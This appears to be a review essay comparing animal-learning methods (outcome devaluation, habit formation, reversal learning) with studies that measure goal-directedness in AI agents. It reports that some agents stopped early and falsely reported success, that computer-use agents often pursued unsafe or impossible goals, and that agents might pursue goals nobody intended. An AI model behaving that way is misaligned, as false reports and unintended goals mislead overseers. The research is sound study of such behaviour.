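The old favorite begins the reversal about 14 times as strong as a typical alternative when *u* is −1, and nearly 190 times as strong when *u* is +1. Each unrewarded attempt reduces its strength by a tenth, so if nothing else changed, it would match a typical alternative after about 25 failures in the first case and about 50 in the second.

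Changing *u* can also affect which solution the animal finds. Lea and colleagues simulated a puzzle box for squirrels in which two of eight responses released a nut. The simulated squirrel was initially more inclined to try one of the two, but learned the other more readily when it released a nut. With *u* at −1, the squirrel almost always settled on the response it was first inclined to try, and needed about 83 responses to get 60 nuts. With *u* at +1, it most often settled on the response that was easier to learn, and needed about 131.

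The animal with the lower *u* has the same learning rule, and the same response earns it a reward. It differs only in the step from strengths to choices, though an observer could easily describe it as more flexible, or as better at getting what it wants. Language models have a comparable setting, called *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks something other than its top-ranked continuation and which a developer can change without retraining the model. If a higher temperature helped a model stop repeating a failed approach, its score on a flexibility test would rise without any change in what the model had learned or in any goal training had given it.

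But *u* can't fully explain flexibility in real animals. Lowering it speeds up both learning and reversal, so if animals differed only in *u*, the fastest learners would also be the fastest to reverse. Among the mynas and scrub-jays, faster learners were slower to reverse. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate learning speed from reversal speed by changing *u*. Animals must differ in at least one other way that affects these tests, such as how firmly they hold on to what they have learned.

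### A correlation of 0.95 in AI agents

The evidence from AI seems at first to favor a single trait. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict how well AI agents would do on long tasks. They suspected that success depended on simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, so they built small computer-generated tests of these abilities and compared the scores with results on SWE-bench, a test in which models must fix problems reported in real software projects. A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other simple tests correlated at more than 0.8.

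A correlation of 0.95 is very high by the standards of animal research, but its reliability depends on the number of models tested. With five models, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to nearly 1, and with 20, from about 0.88 to 0.98. The highest of several correlations is also likely to be partly due to chance. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their method predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars, and they expect to improve it by testing more models on more of these small tests.

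Even if the figure holds up, the explanation may be general capability. Stronger models do better than weaker ones at most things, so nearly any two tests will correlate if the models range from weak to strong. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores for a similar reason, because older children have bigger feet and read better. To find out whether adaptability contributes anything more, a researcher could add a test of general capability that requires no adaptation, such as factual questions, and calculate the *partial correlation*:

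r(A,S | G) = [r(A,S) − r(A,G) × r(S,G)] / √[(1 − r(A,G)²) × (1 − r(S,G)²)]

A is the adaptability score, S the SWE-bench score and G the general capability score. The result is the correlation between A and S after controlling for G. If A and S each correlate with G at 0.9, the correlation between them falls from 0.95 to 0.74, so adaptability is still strongly related to the SWE-bench score. If they each correlate with G at 0.97, it falls to 0.15.

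General capability explains some of Brown and colleagues' other results at least as well as a separate trait of adaptability does. One of their tests takes only about ten steps, yet its scores correlated strongly with scores on many others that take hundreds. Such a test could be very useful for predicting which agents will soon manage dangerous tasks. But if it works because it measures general capability, calling it a test of adaptability adds no reason to think that a high-scoring agent has goals.

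Failures on longer tasks are similarly hard to interpret. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had nine leading models develop a piece of software over 5 to 15 steps, each building on code that the agent had written or modified earlier. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed whole tasks. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. The low completion rate could mean that working with one's own earlier decisions requires a kind of flexibility that fixing a single bug doesn't. But it could also arise if every step needed exactly the same ability, since an agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each step would pass ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time.

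In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) examined results from METR, an organization that measures AI agents by how long their tasks take people. If the models differed only in overall strength, the strength of any two would predict how closely their results matched. Ududec instead found unexplained blocks in the correlations between models. He could reproduce the pattern between models by treating a long task as a series of steps, but this did not explain the structure among the tasks. The blocks are a reason to doubt that one score captures everything, but they don't show that flexibility is part of what it misses. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, which could also make their results similar.

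Tests that change one thing at a time give clearer signs of separate abilities. In Wibowo and colleagues' gridworlds, which change was hardest depended on the algorithm, and many of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested could handle a broken tool but not a reworded request.

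## How to tell goal-directed action from habit

A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may do so because it expects food and wants it, or because it always presses the lever in that box. An observer can't tell which while the food keeps coming. An AI agent that copes well with new conditions raises the same problem, since it might be choosing actions for their results or might just have many responses that happen to work. For a long time, much of the argument among animal researchers was about which explanation to assume, but they eventually found a good experiment for telling the two apart.

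### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan argued that nobody should explain what an animal does by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough to explain it. This rule is now called *Morgan's canon*. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony used to put his head out between the railings, and one day he happened to do it under the latch. It took him weeks of trying other gaps before he went straight to the right one. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

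The story supports Morgan's explanation of Tony better than it supports the canon. Morgan had seen how the dog learned, and without that evidence the lower explanation would only have been a guess. He later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability. Mikhalevich and colleagues hold a similar view.

Applying the canon automatically is even harder to defend for AI, because it is often unclear which explanation is the lower one. A vast table of memorized responses involves no planning, but a short program that plans could be much simpler to write down. The canon also guards only against wrongly attributing a goal. Wrongly denying that a rat has a goal does little harm, but researchers who wrongly deny that a capable AI agent has one may miss a danger.

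### Crediting an animal with too much or too little

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use Clever Hans as their example of crediting an animal with too much. The horse answered questions by tapping a hoof. To find out how he did it, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions and what Hans could see. Hans could answer strangers, so his owner wasn't secretly signaling to him on purpose. But he usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Questioners moved very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them move.

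Hans may well have been tapping to get a treat, which would make him goal-directed even though he wasn't doing arithmetic. The observers were wrong about how he got the answers. Voudouris and colleagues see a similar error in claims that neural networks recognize objects the way people do. These networks can match or beat people at naming what is in a picture, but changes to the picture too small for a person to notice can ruin their accuracy. They seem to rely mostly on textures and other surface features.

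Researchers made the opposite mistake with the dogs that followed a container instead of the treat it had held. They concluded that dogs lacked *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. But the container also made dogs do worse in an easier version of the test, where they could see the treat move, so the original failures were poor evidence that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects.

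Researchers made both corrections by changing one feature of the test, such as what the horse could see or whether there was a container, and finding that the behavior depended on it. They did not rely on a rule about which explanation to prefer.

### Pulling up food on a string

Changing one feature also helped researchers study a more disputed feat, in which some birds get meat that hangs from a perch on a long string. The bird has to pull up a loop, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. A few birds manage it at the first attempt. One explanation is insight, meaning that the bird works out the solution in its head before starting. Another is that each pull brings the meat a little closer, which rewards the bird and keeps it pulling.

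In 2010, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a version of the string-pulling task in which it was hard to see the meat rise. Crows that already knew how to pull strings became less efficient and made more errors. Inexperienced crows either failed or found the solution by trial and error. When the researchers added a mirror that let the birds see the meat, two inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced ones.

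The mirror is the useful control because it changed what the crows could see while pulling but not what they had to understand. If they had planned the whole sequence in advance, seeing the meat move should have mattered less. The result doesn't rule out understanding, though, since a person who knows how to thread a needle still does it badly in the dark. Taylor and colleagues concluded only that spontaneous string pulling might depend on feedback rather than insight.

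A coding agent that reruns its tests after every edit gets immediate feedback, like a crow that can see the meat as it pulls. The agent may reach a working program because it sees each small improvement at once, and a tester could find out how much this feedback matters by withholding the test results for a while. But a crow that depends on feedback may still be pulling because it wants the meat, so researchers have to change the outcome to find out whether an animal is acting for the sake of it.

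### Making the food worthless

This is what *outcome devaluation* does. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with the same basic design:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, whatever they did.
2. The researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food the lever had earned, and for the control group it was the free food.
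3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) gave rats an aversion to one of two foods by injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill after they ate. Rats with an aversion to the food from the lever pressed it less than control rats, which had an aversion to the other food. This happened whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within each session. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so feeling sick in general can't explain the difference.

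The test without food matters because a rat with nothing but a habit would also slow down if pressing kept producing something nasty. Suppose a rat simply has a tendency to press, of strength *h*, which each press adjusts according to the reward *r* that follows:

h ← h + 0.1 · (r − h)

After long training with food worth 1, *h* is close to 1. Making the food sickening while the rat is away from the lever doesn't change *h*, because the rat hasn't pressed. If no food comes during the test, *r* is 0 and the first press lowers *h* to 0.9 in both groups. If the researchers did deliver food, *r* might be −1 for the experimental rats and still 1 for the control rats. The first press would then lower *h* to 0.8 in the experimental group and leave it at 1 in the control group, so the groups would differ even if the rats acted only from habit.

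A goal-directed rat behaves differently because it uses what it knows about the lever:

value of pressing = P(food | press) × value of food

Pressing the lever loses its value as soon as the food does, before the rat has pressed again. If the experimental rats press less than the control rats in a test where no food comes, they must have learned that the lever produces that particular food.

Other experiments confirm that feedback can hide a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing for a devalued food when none arrived, but pressed less once it did. The same rats were already visiting the food tray less, so the aversion had worked but hadn't affected their pressing.

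Devaluation can still mislead, as Balleine and colleagues found. They trained thirsty rats to earn water by performing two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats then earned sugar solution in a single session. Eight of them had an injection immediately afterward to put them off the sugar, and the other eight had one six hours later, which was too late to have that effect. In the test without reward, the first eight performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often.

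The first action was not necessarily a habit. In a further experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again after their illness, and those rats did cut back on that action. They apparently had to taste the sugar to learn that they no longer liked it. Balleine and colleagues think the second action declined for a different reason, which is that things close to a reward attract an animal fairly directly, without much thought about what its action will achieve. So a rat can fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the outcome is bad, or appear to pass for reasons that have little to do with planning. Different steps within one smooth sequence can also depend on the outcome in different ways.

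### How practice produces habits

With enough training, many rats stop responding to devaluation and press for food they would refuse to eat if offered it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual interpretation, that the animal has come to connect the response with the situation and no longer has the food in mind.

The amount of practice only partly determines whether a habit forms. When rats can press a lever at any time during a session, a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's group let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats were still goal-directed.

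About half the tones had ended without any food. The researchers compared this with a version in which every tone brought at least one reward, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought a reward, but remained goal-directed when only about half did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable. Predictability doesn't explain everything, since habits formed under both conditions when the signal was the lever sliding into the box.

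Habits also depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do. An unexpected reward or a change of context can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Moving an animal somewhere new may therefore change which process controls its behavior, so a test there may not show how the animal usually behaves. If AI agents are similar, a test in unfamiliar conditions could bring out goal-directed behavior that is rare in ordinary use. Unfamiliar conditions could also make AI agents more habitual, so testers would need to run the same devaluation test in familiar and unfamiliar settings.

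Overtraining produces habits less reliably in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through very long training.

### When the action no longer makes a difference

A companion test leaves the food as good as ever and breaks the connection between the action and the food. What matters is how much more likely food is if the rat presses:

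ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets food in 5 percent of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise. The researchers then start delivering food in 5 percent of the other seconds too. ΔP falls from 0.05 to zero, so the rat would get just as much food by doing nothing. A goal-directed rat should press less, while a rat with a habit should carry on for longer, because food still follows its presses as often as before.

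Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the tray. Researchers can check for this by giving another group the same amount of a different free food. Those rats can still get the original food only by pressing, so they have a reason to continue. Many researchers call an action goal-directed only if it responds to changes both in the outcome's value and in whether the action causes the outcome.

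Schulz and Scheuber ran a related experiment on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions for only one of them. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which would happen by chance only about once in 65,000 tries, so having had control evidently affected later learning. However, the experiment was about helplessness and did not test whether a model would give up an action that no longer had any effect.

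### A useless key

The closest AI counterpart to these tests is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The agent received the complete grid as text, chose one move at a time, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes.

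All of the agent's moves were optimal on open floors, but only about two thirds were in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids.

That is some evidence against a crude habit such as always heading right, but less than it seems, because the mirror image of a random grid is much like any other random grid. An agent that was good at going right and bad at going left would do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, and these changes could cancel out. Measuring how much the agent's score changed on each grid, in either direction, would be more informative. The agent also hadn't been trained on the original grids, so, unlike a rat whose food goes bad, it had learned nothing about them that the researchers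 could then disrupt.

The grids with keys come closer to devaluation. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key worthless. They also built grids with two equally short paths and put a useless key on one.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
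| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 75 percent of the agent's non-optimal moves went toward the key, but fewer than 3 moves in 100 were non-optimal, so only about 2 in 100 were detours toward the key. Random mistakes would also take the agent closer to the key, perhaps up to half the time. The two-path grids give a better comparison, because an agent that took either path equally often would pick up the key in about 50 percent of runs. This agent picked it up in 67 percent, which suggests a real bias. Its slightly lower success rate with a key could easily be chance, given about 100 runs of each kind.

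Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed. They explained how keys and doors work and included a warning, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that gave this warning too much weight might fetch a key without checking for a door. Repeating the test with a useless object that the instructions mentioned only as decoration would help distinguish between these explanations.

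Either way, the agent could plan a route well and still take a detour for something that usually matters. In that respect it is more like the dogs that followed the empty container than like an overtrained rat. The agent had never earned rewards with keys in these grids, and no fixed movement would have taken it to the key from every position, so its behavior should be called "habit-like" at most.

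### What the probes added

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model with *probes*, small programs that learn to predict something about the situation from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right about 70 percent of the time. It nearly always labeled the goal's true square as the goal, but it gave several neighboring squares the same label. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

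The researchers used these blurry maps to reconsider the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Many mistakes may therefore have come from the agent heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were. Some of these matches will be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The maps accounted for more of the agent's moves when the researchers allowed for several possible locations of the agent and the goal, but allowing more locations also makes more moves count as correct.

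The model wrote out some reasoning before each move, and its internal activity changed as it did so. Before the reasoning, the probe recovered the map with 75 percent accuracy, and another probe predicted the next move with 41.5 percent accuracy. Afterward, accuracy fell to 60 percent for the map and rose to 66.5 percent for the next move. The probes found only weak traces of longer plans. The best of them predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of runs, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

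A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues copied activity into the current run from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying it into a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying it into every layer did, but replacing that much activity is not very different from showing the model another grid. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent used the map the probe had found to choose its moves.

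The probes also don't explain the agent's behavior with the key, because the researchers used them only on plain grids. On a grid with a useless key, the probes might show whether the model wrongly represented a door or had labeled the key as a goal. The agent's path alone can't distinguish between these errors.

The study also tested only one small model with its reasoning set to low, which is a narrow basis for claims about AI agents in general. The agent could see the whole grid and had little need to remember anything. Arghal and colleagues had planned a version with most of the grid hidden, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model, avoided the walls but still went back toward dead ends it had already seen. The researchers dropped that version because they couldn't tell whether an agent lacked ability or goal-directedness.

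### Habit, ignorance or a different goal

An agent that keeps fetching a useless key may have a habit, or it may have come to want keys, as the agent in Keys and Chests seemed to. Devaluation alone doesn't separate these cases, because both agents carry on. Researchers who study rats can also check whether the animal will eat the food. The same logic gives three sets of predictions for an agent whose usual action no longer serves the intended goal:

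| What drives the action | Without feedback | If someone offers the outcome directly | If the usual route is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Stops | Turns it down | Doesn't look for another route |
| A habit | Carries on | Turns it down | Repeats the old action |
| A different goal | Carries on | Takes it | Looks for another route |

The bottom row should cause the most concern, because the agent would be using its flexibility to pursue a goal nobody intended it to have. Real cases will probably fit these categories less neatly, especially if an agent has both a habit and a weak preference.

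Measuring how long an agent persists is not a good substitute for these checks. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting the measurements a model takes before it settles on an estimate of height. But language models can get stuck in a loop when they have to repeat the same output, so a high count could come from deliberate effort or from a kind of habit.

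In a stock-trading experiment by Arike and colleagues, AI agents that spent longer on an instrumental goal drifted further from their main goal afterward, which looks a little like overtraining. When the researchers asked the agents what their goal was, the answers changed along with the trades, and those that no longer gave the original goal nearly always described a blend of the two goals. An overtrained rat presses for food it doesn't want, but these agents mostly described the goal they were acting on. This suggests that their goal had changed, not that they had formed a habit, unless they were just inferring their goal from the record of their own trades.

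As of late 2026, no one seems to have completed a devaluation test on language model agents that follows the rat design, but Schulz and Scheuber have proposed one. Two identical copies of an agent would learn to earn a reward, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenters would then make the reward worthless, either by telling the agent or by silently setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. The silent method seems better for judging goals, because an agent that stops after being told the reward is worthless may just be responding to a hint about what people want.

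Schulz and Scheuber designed the test to study compulsive behavior. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for outcomes that had become worthless, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. So an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have an overly strong habit, or it may not know what its action leads to. If the cause is habit, this behavior should appear only after long training, and the agent should still be able to say what each action earns. If the cause is poor knowledge, brief and long training should give similar results.

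A language model can also imitate the pattern by reproducing descriptions of habits from its training data. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask models from other developers to predict the results in advance, and would not count a predicted result in favor of either explanation. They would also give a written description of the training to a copy of the model that had not gone through it, and see whether the copy behaved the same way.

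The most informative test would be to silence whatever connects the cue directly to the response. If habit is the cause, the outcome should then affect the agent's behavior again. Experimenters can do this only if they can tell the parts of the agent that produce habits from the parts that plan. In rats, control shifts from one region of the striatum, a brain structure, to another as a habit forms, so researchers know roughly where to intervene. Arghal and colleagues could not change a single move by altering one layer, which suggests that it will be harder to know where to intervene in a language model.

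## Whether goals can be read from behavior in new conditions

Testers who don't know where to look inside a language model can still try to infer its goals from its behavior. Suppose an agent enters a maze it has never seen and finds the exit. Getting out may have been its goal, or it may have followed the left-hand wall, which happened to lead to the exit. Researchers have proposed several measures of how strongly behavior supports the first explanation. These measures capture different things, and each relies on assumptions that nobody can confirm just by watching the agent.

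### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behavior. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right." An *agent* has a goal, and an observer predicts its actions by working out what would achieve that goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to explain a system by its beliefs and goals when this helps to predict what it does.

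A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because wanting to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device and agent descriptions are about equally short. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as wanting to win is much simpler than listing its internal settings, so it can count as an agent even though it only reacts to the current board position.

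If an observer starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

The observer finds P(behavior | agent) by working out how likely the behavior would be under each possible goal, allowing for mistakes by the agent, and averaging the results. P(behavior | device) is a similar average over possible rules.

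Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld with four colored balloons. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. A device chose each move using only its previous move and whatever was in the cell ahead. The researchers then made up several paths and compared the explanations:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
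| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy walk to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect walk to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to lead there. Neither the goal explanation nor the device explanation predicted the random path well, though the device explanation was slightly better.

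On another path, the system headed for the magenta balloon but turned back and went to the green one. The device explanation was better when the researchers assumed that an agent would keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far better when they allowed occasional changes of goal. An observer studying AI agents would also have to decide whether to allow for changes of goal, since a user can give an agent a new task at any time.

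Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and call it a subjective probability. If the observer allows a device to be any computer program, for example, the device can include a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds only limited complexity. If the observer penalizes programs that take a long time to run, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agents to compensate, but somebody still has to choose the size of the handicap. Langosco and colleagues used this test to define goal misgeneralization, so whether the CoinRun agent meets their definition also depends partly on such choices.

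### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. It goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The score is

average log P(move | goal) − log(1 / number of possible moves)

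P(move | goal) is the probability given to the mouse's actual move by an observer who assumes the mouse has that goal. The observer can allow for mistakes, and predicts best by giving the cheese a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random between two moves gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and subtracting this from the first term gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two moves.

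A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. It might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese and always run the wrong way. Choosing the simpler explanation is not enough to determine what such an agent wants, as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) indicates.

If observers don't know what an agent's goal might be, they can score its behavior against many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in CliffWorld, a small grid where the agent has to reach a corner without wind blowing it over a cliff. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower it scored, as expected. The researchers then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and tested the best possible agent for each target. As the target grew, these agents scored lower on the goal of reaching it,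 because success at an easier goal was weaker evidence that they were trying. But they still scored highly on the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest target square. The measure had therefore identified a more specific goal than the one the researchers had set.

The score also depends on what the observer records. Suppose a user tells a robot to go left half the time and right the other half, and it always obeys. If the observer records only where the robot ends up, the robot scores 0, because a preference for either side would predict its moves no better than guessing. If the observer also records the instructions, the robot scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that observers need to record the instructions when they study agents that take them. Christiano's question about what happens when someone asks for something else is partly about what to record.

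Going too far in the other direction makes the score meaningless. If the score measures goal-directedness toward the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high on the earlier outcome as on the later one. So observers can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the later outcome. But they may also mistake a means for an end, which would be serious if the agent were collecting money for some other purpose.

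Distribution shifts are also a problem because the score describes behavior only in the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early move takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behavior after a shift, while a spurious one might fit only the original situations. They left this idea for later work, but CoinRun is a good example of it, since once the researchers moved the coin, the goal of going right predicted the agent's path much better than the goal of reaching the coin.

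### How much of its ability a system uses

A system that tries hard may fail because it isn't very capable. To separate effort from ability, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, compares a system's performance with what it could do if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full capability − random)

The result is 0 for a system that does no better than acting at random and 1 for one that uses its abilities fully.

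Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, and each block's height is a random number between 5 and 10 cm. From shortest to tallest, the four blocks average 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and the best two make a 17 cm one. If the agent's towers average 16 cm but it could average 17 cm with full effort, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. If it can't measure blocks very well and could average only 16.5 cm with full effort, the same 16 cm average gives a score of (16 − 15) / (16.5 − 15), or about 0.67. If 16 cm is the best it can average, it scores 1.

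The score therefore depends on correctly estimating the best the agent can do. Everitt and colleagues did this by giving each model the parts of a task separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of one block using a tool with a typical error of 10 percent. A single reading of an 8 cm block would typically be off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 readings by only about 0.2 cm. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured every block as carefully as it had measured the single block.

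This method assumes that models use more of their ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model also falls short of its ability on the small tasks, the method will underestimate its ceiling and give it too high a score. In the illustration, an agent capable of 17 cm would score 0.67 instead of 0.5 if the small tasks put its ceiling at 16.5 cm.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks:

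- **Information Gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest tower possible from two of them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** work out the same two towers and build them, although 20 percent of actions change to random ones and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
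- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. On one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without doing so. Its three highest readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm, too close together to show reliably which block was tallest.

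No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its only task but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so it scored lower. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its Information Gathering results, but they remained well below its estimated ceiling.

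Two of these models could therefore recover well from disruptions and still be somewhat careless about measuring. Recovering from a disruption seems an unreliable sign of how fully a system will pursue its goal when nothing has gone wrong. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which could conflict with measuring carefully and so lower the score. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a system with a low score might be pursuing some other goal with all its ability.

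These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also had to leave out models trained to reason at length, because those models kept making up the environment's responses. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on later models. The grid experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a newer model but compared its moves with the best possible ones, without adjusting for its capabilities.

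*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether computer-use agents built on newer models pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or impossible. On average, they did so 80.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3 percent. This is compatible with what Everitt and colleagues found, since an agent can put too little effort into a task and still fail to notice that it should stop.

### Two explanations of the same patients

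Even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. From its training, the AI knows exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at the same fixed level.

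Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor an observer can tell apart. The table gives two world models the AI might have. Each cell lists treatment A's result first and treatment B's second.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Recovers in training? | On the second drug, model 1 | On the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the fixed level | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
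| 2 | At another level | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | At another level | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | At the fixed level | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | At another level | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| **Recovery rate** | | **40% / 60%** | **20% / 80%** | **80% / 40%** |

Both models fit all the training data. Their predictions differ only about what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of types 2, 3 and 5, which nobody has seen. An AI with model 1 will choose B for patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 will choose A.

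Bellot and colleagues calculate the AI's *preference gap*, which is how much better it expects one treatment to be than the other. The 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure was already at the fixed level add 0.2 to the gap in favor of B, because type 1 recovers only with B and type 4 recovers with either. The AI could believe anything about the other 60 percent. At one extreme, it might think that all of them would recover with A and none with B, so the gap in favor of B would be 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. At the other extreme, it might think that all of them would recover with B and none with A, so the gap in favor of A would be −0.2 − 0.6, or −0.8.

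An observer can rule out A only if B looks better in every world model that fits the data, which means the minimum gap in favor of B must be above zero. That minimum is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. The minimum gap in favor of A is −0.8, so the observer can't rule out B either. This is true even though the observer knows that the AI's goal is recovery, and the AI always chooses the treatment it expects to work best.

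Inferring a goal from a surprising choice is equally hard. Suppose model 1 is correct but the AI gives A to patients on the second drug, and only 20 percent of them recover. The AI might want something other than recovery, or it might want recovery and believe model 2.

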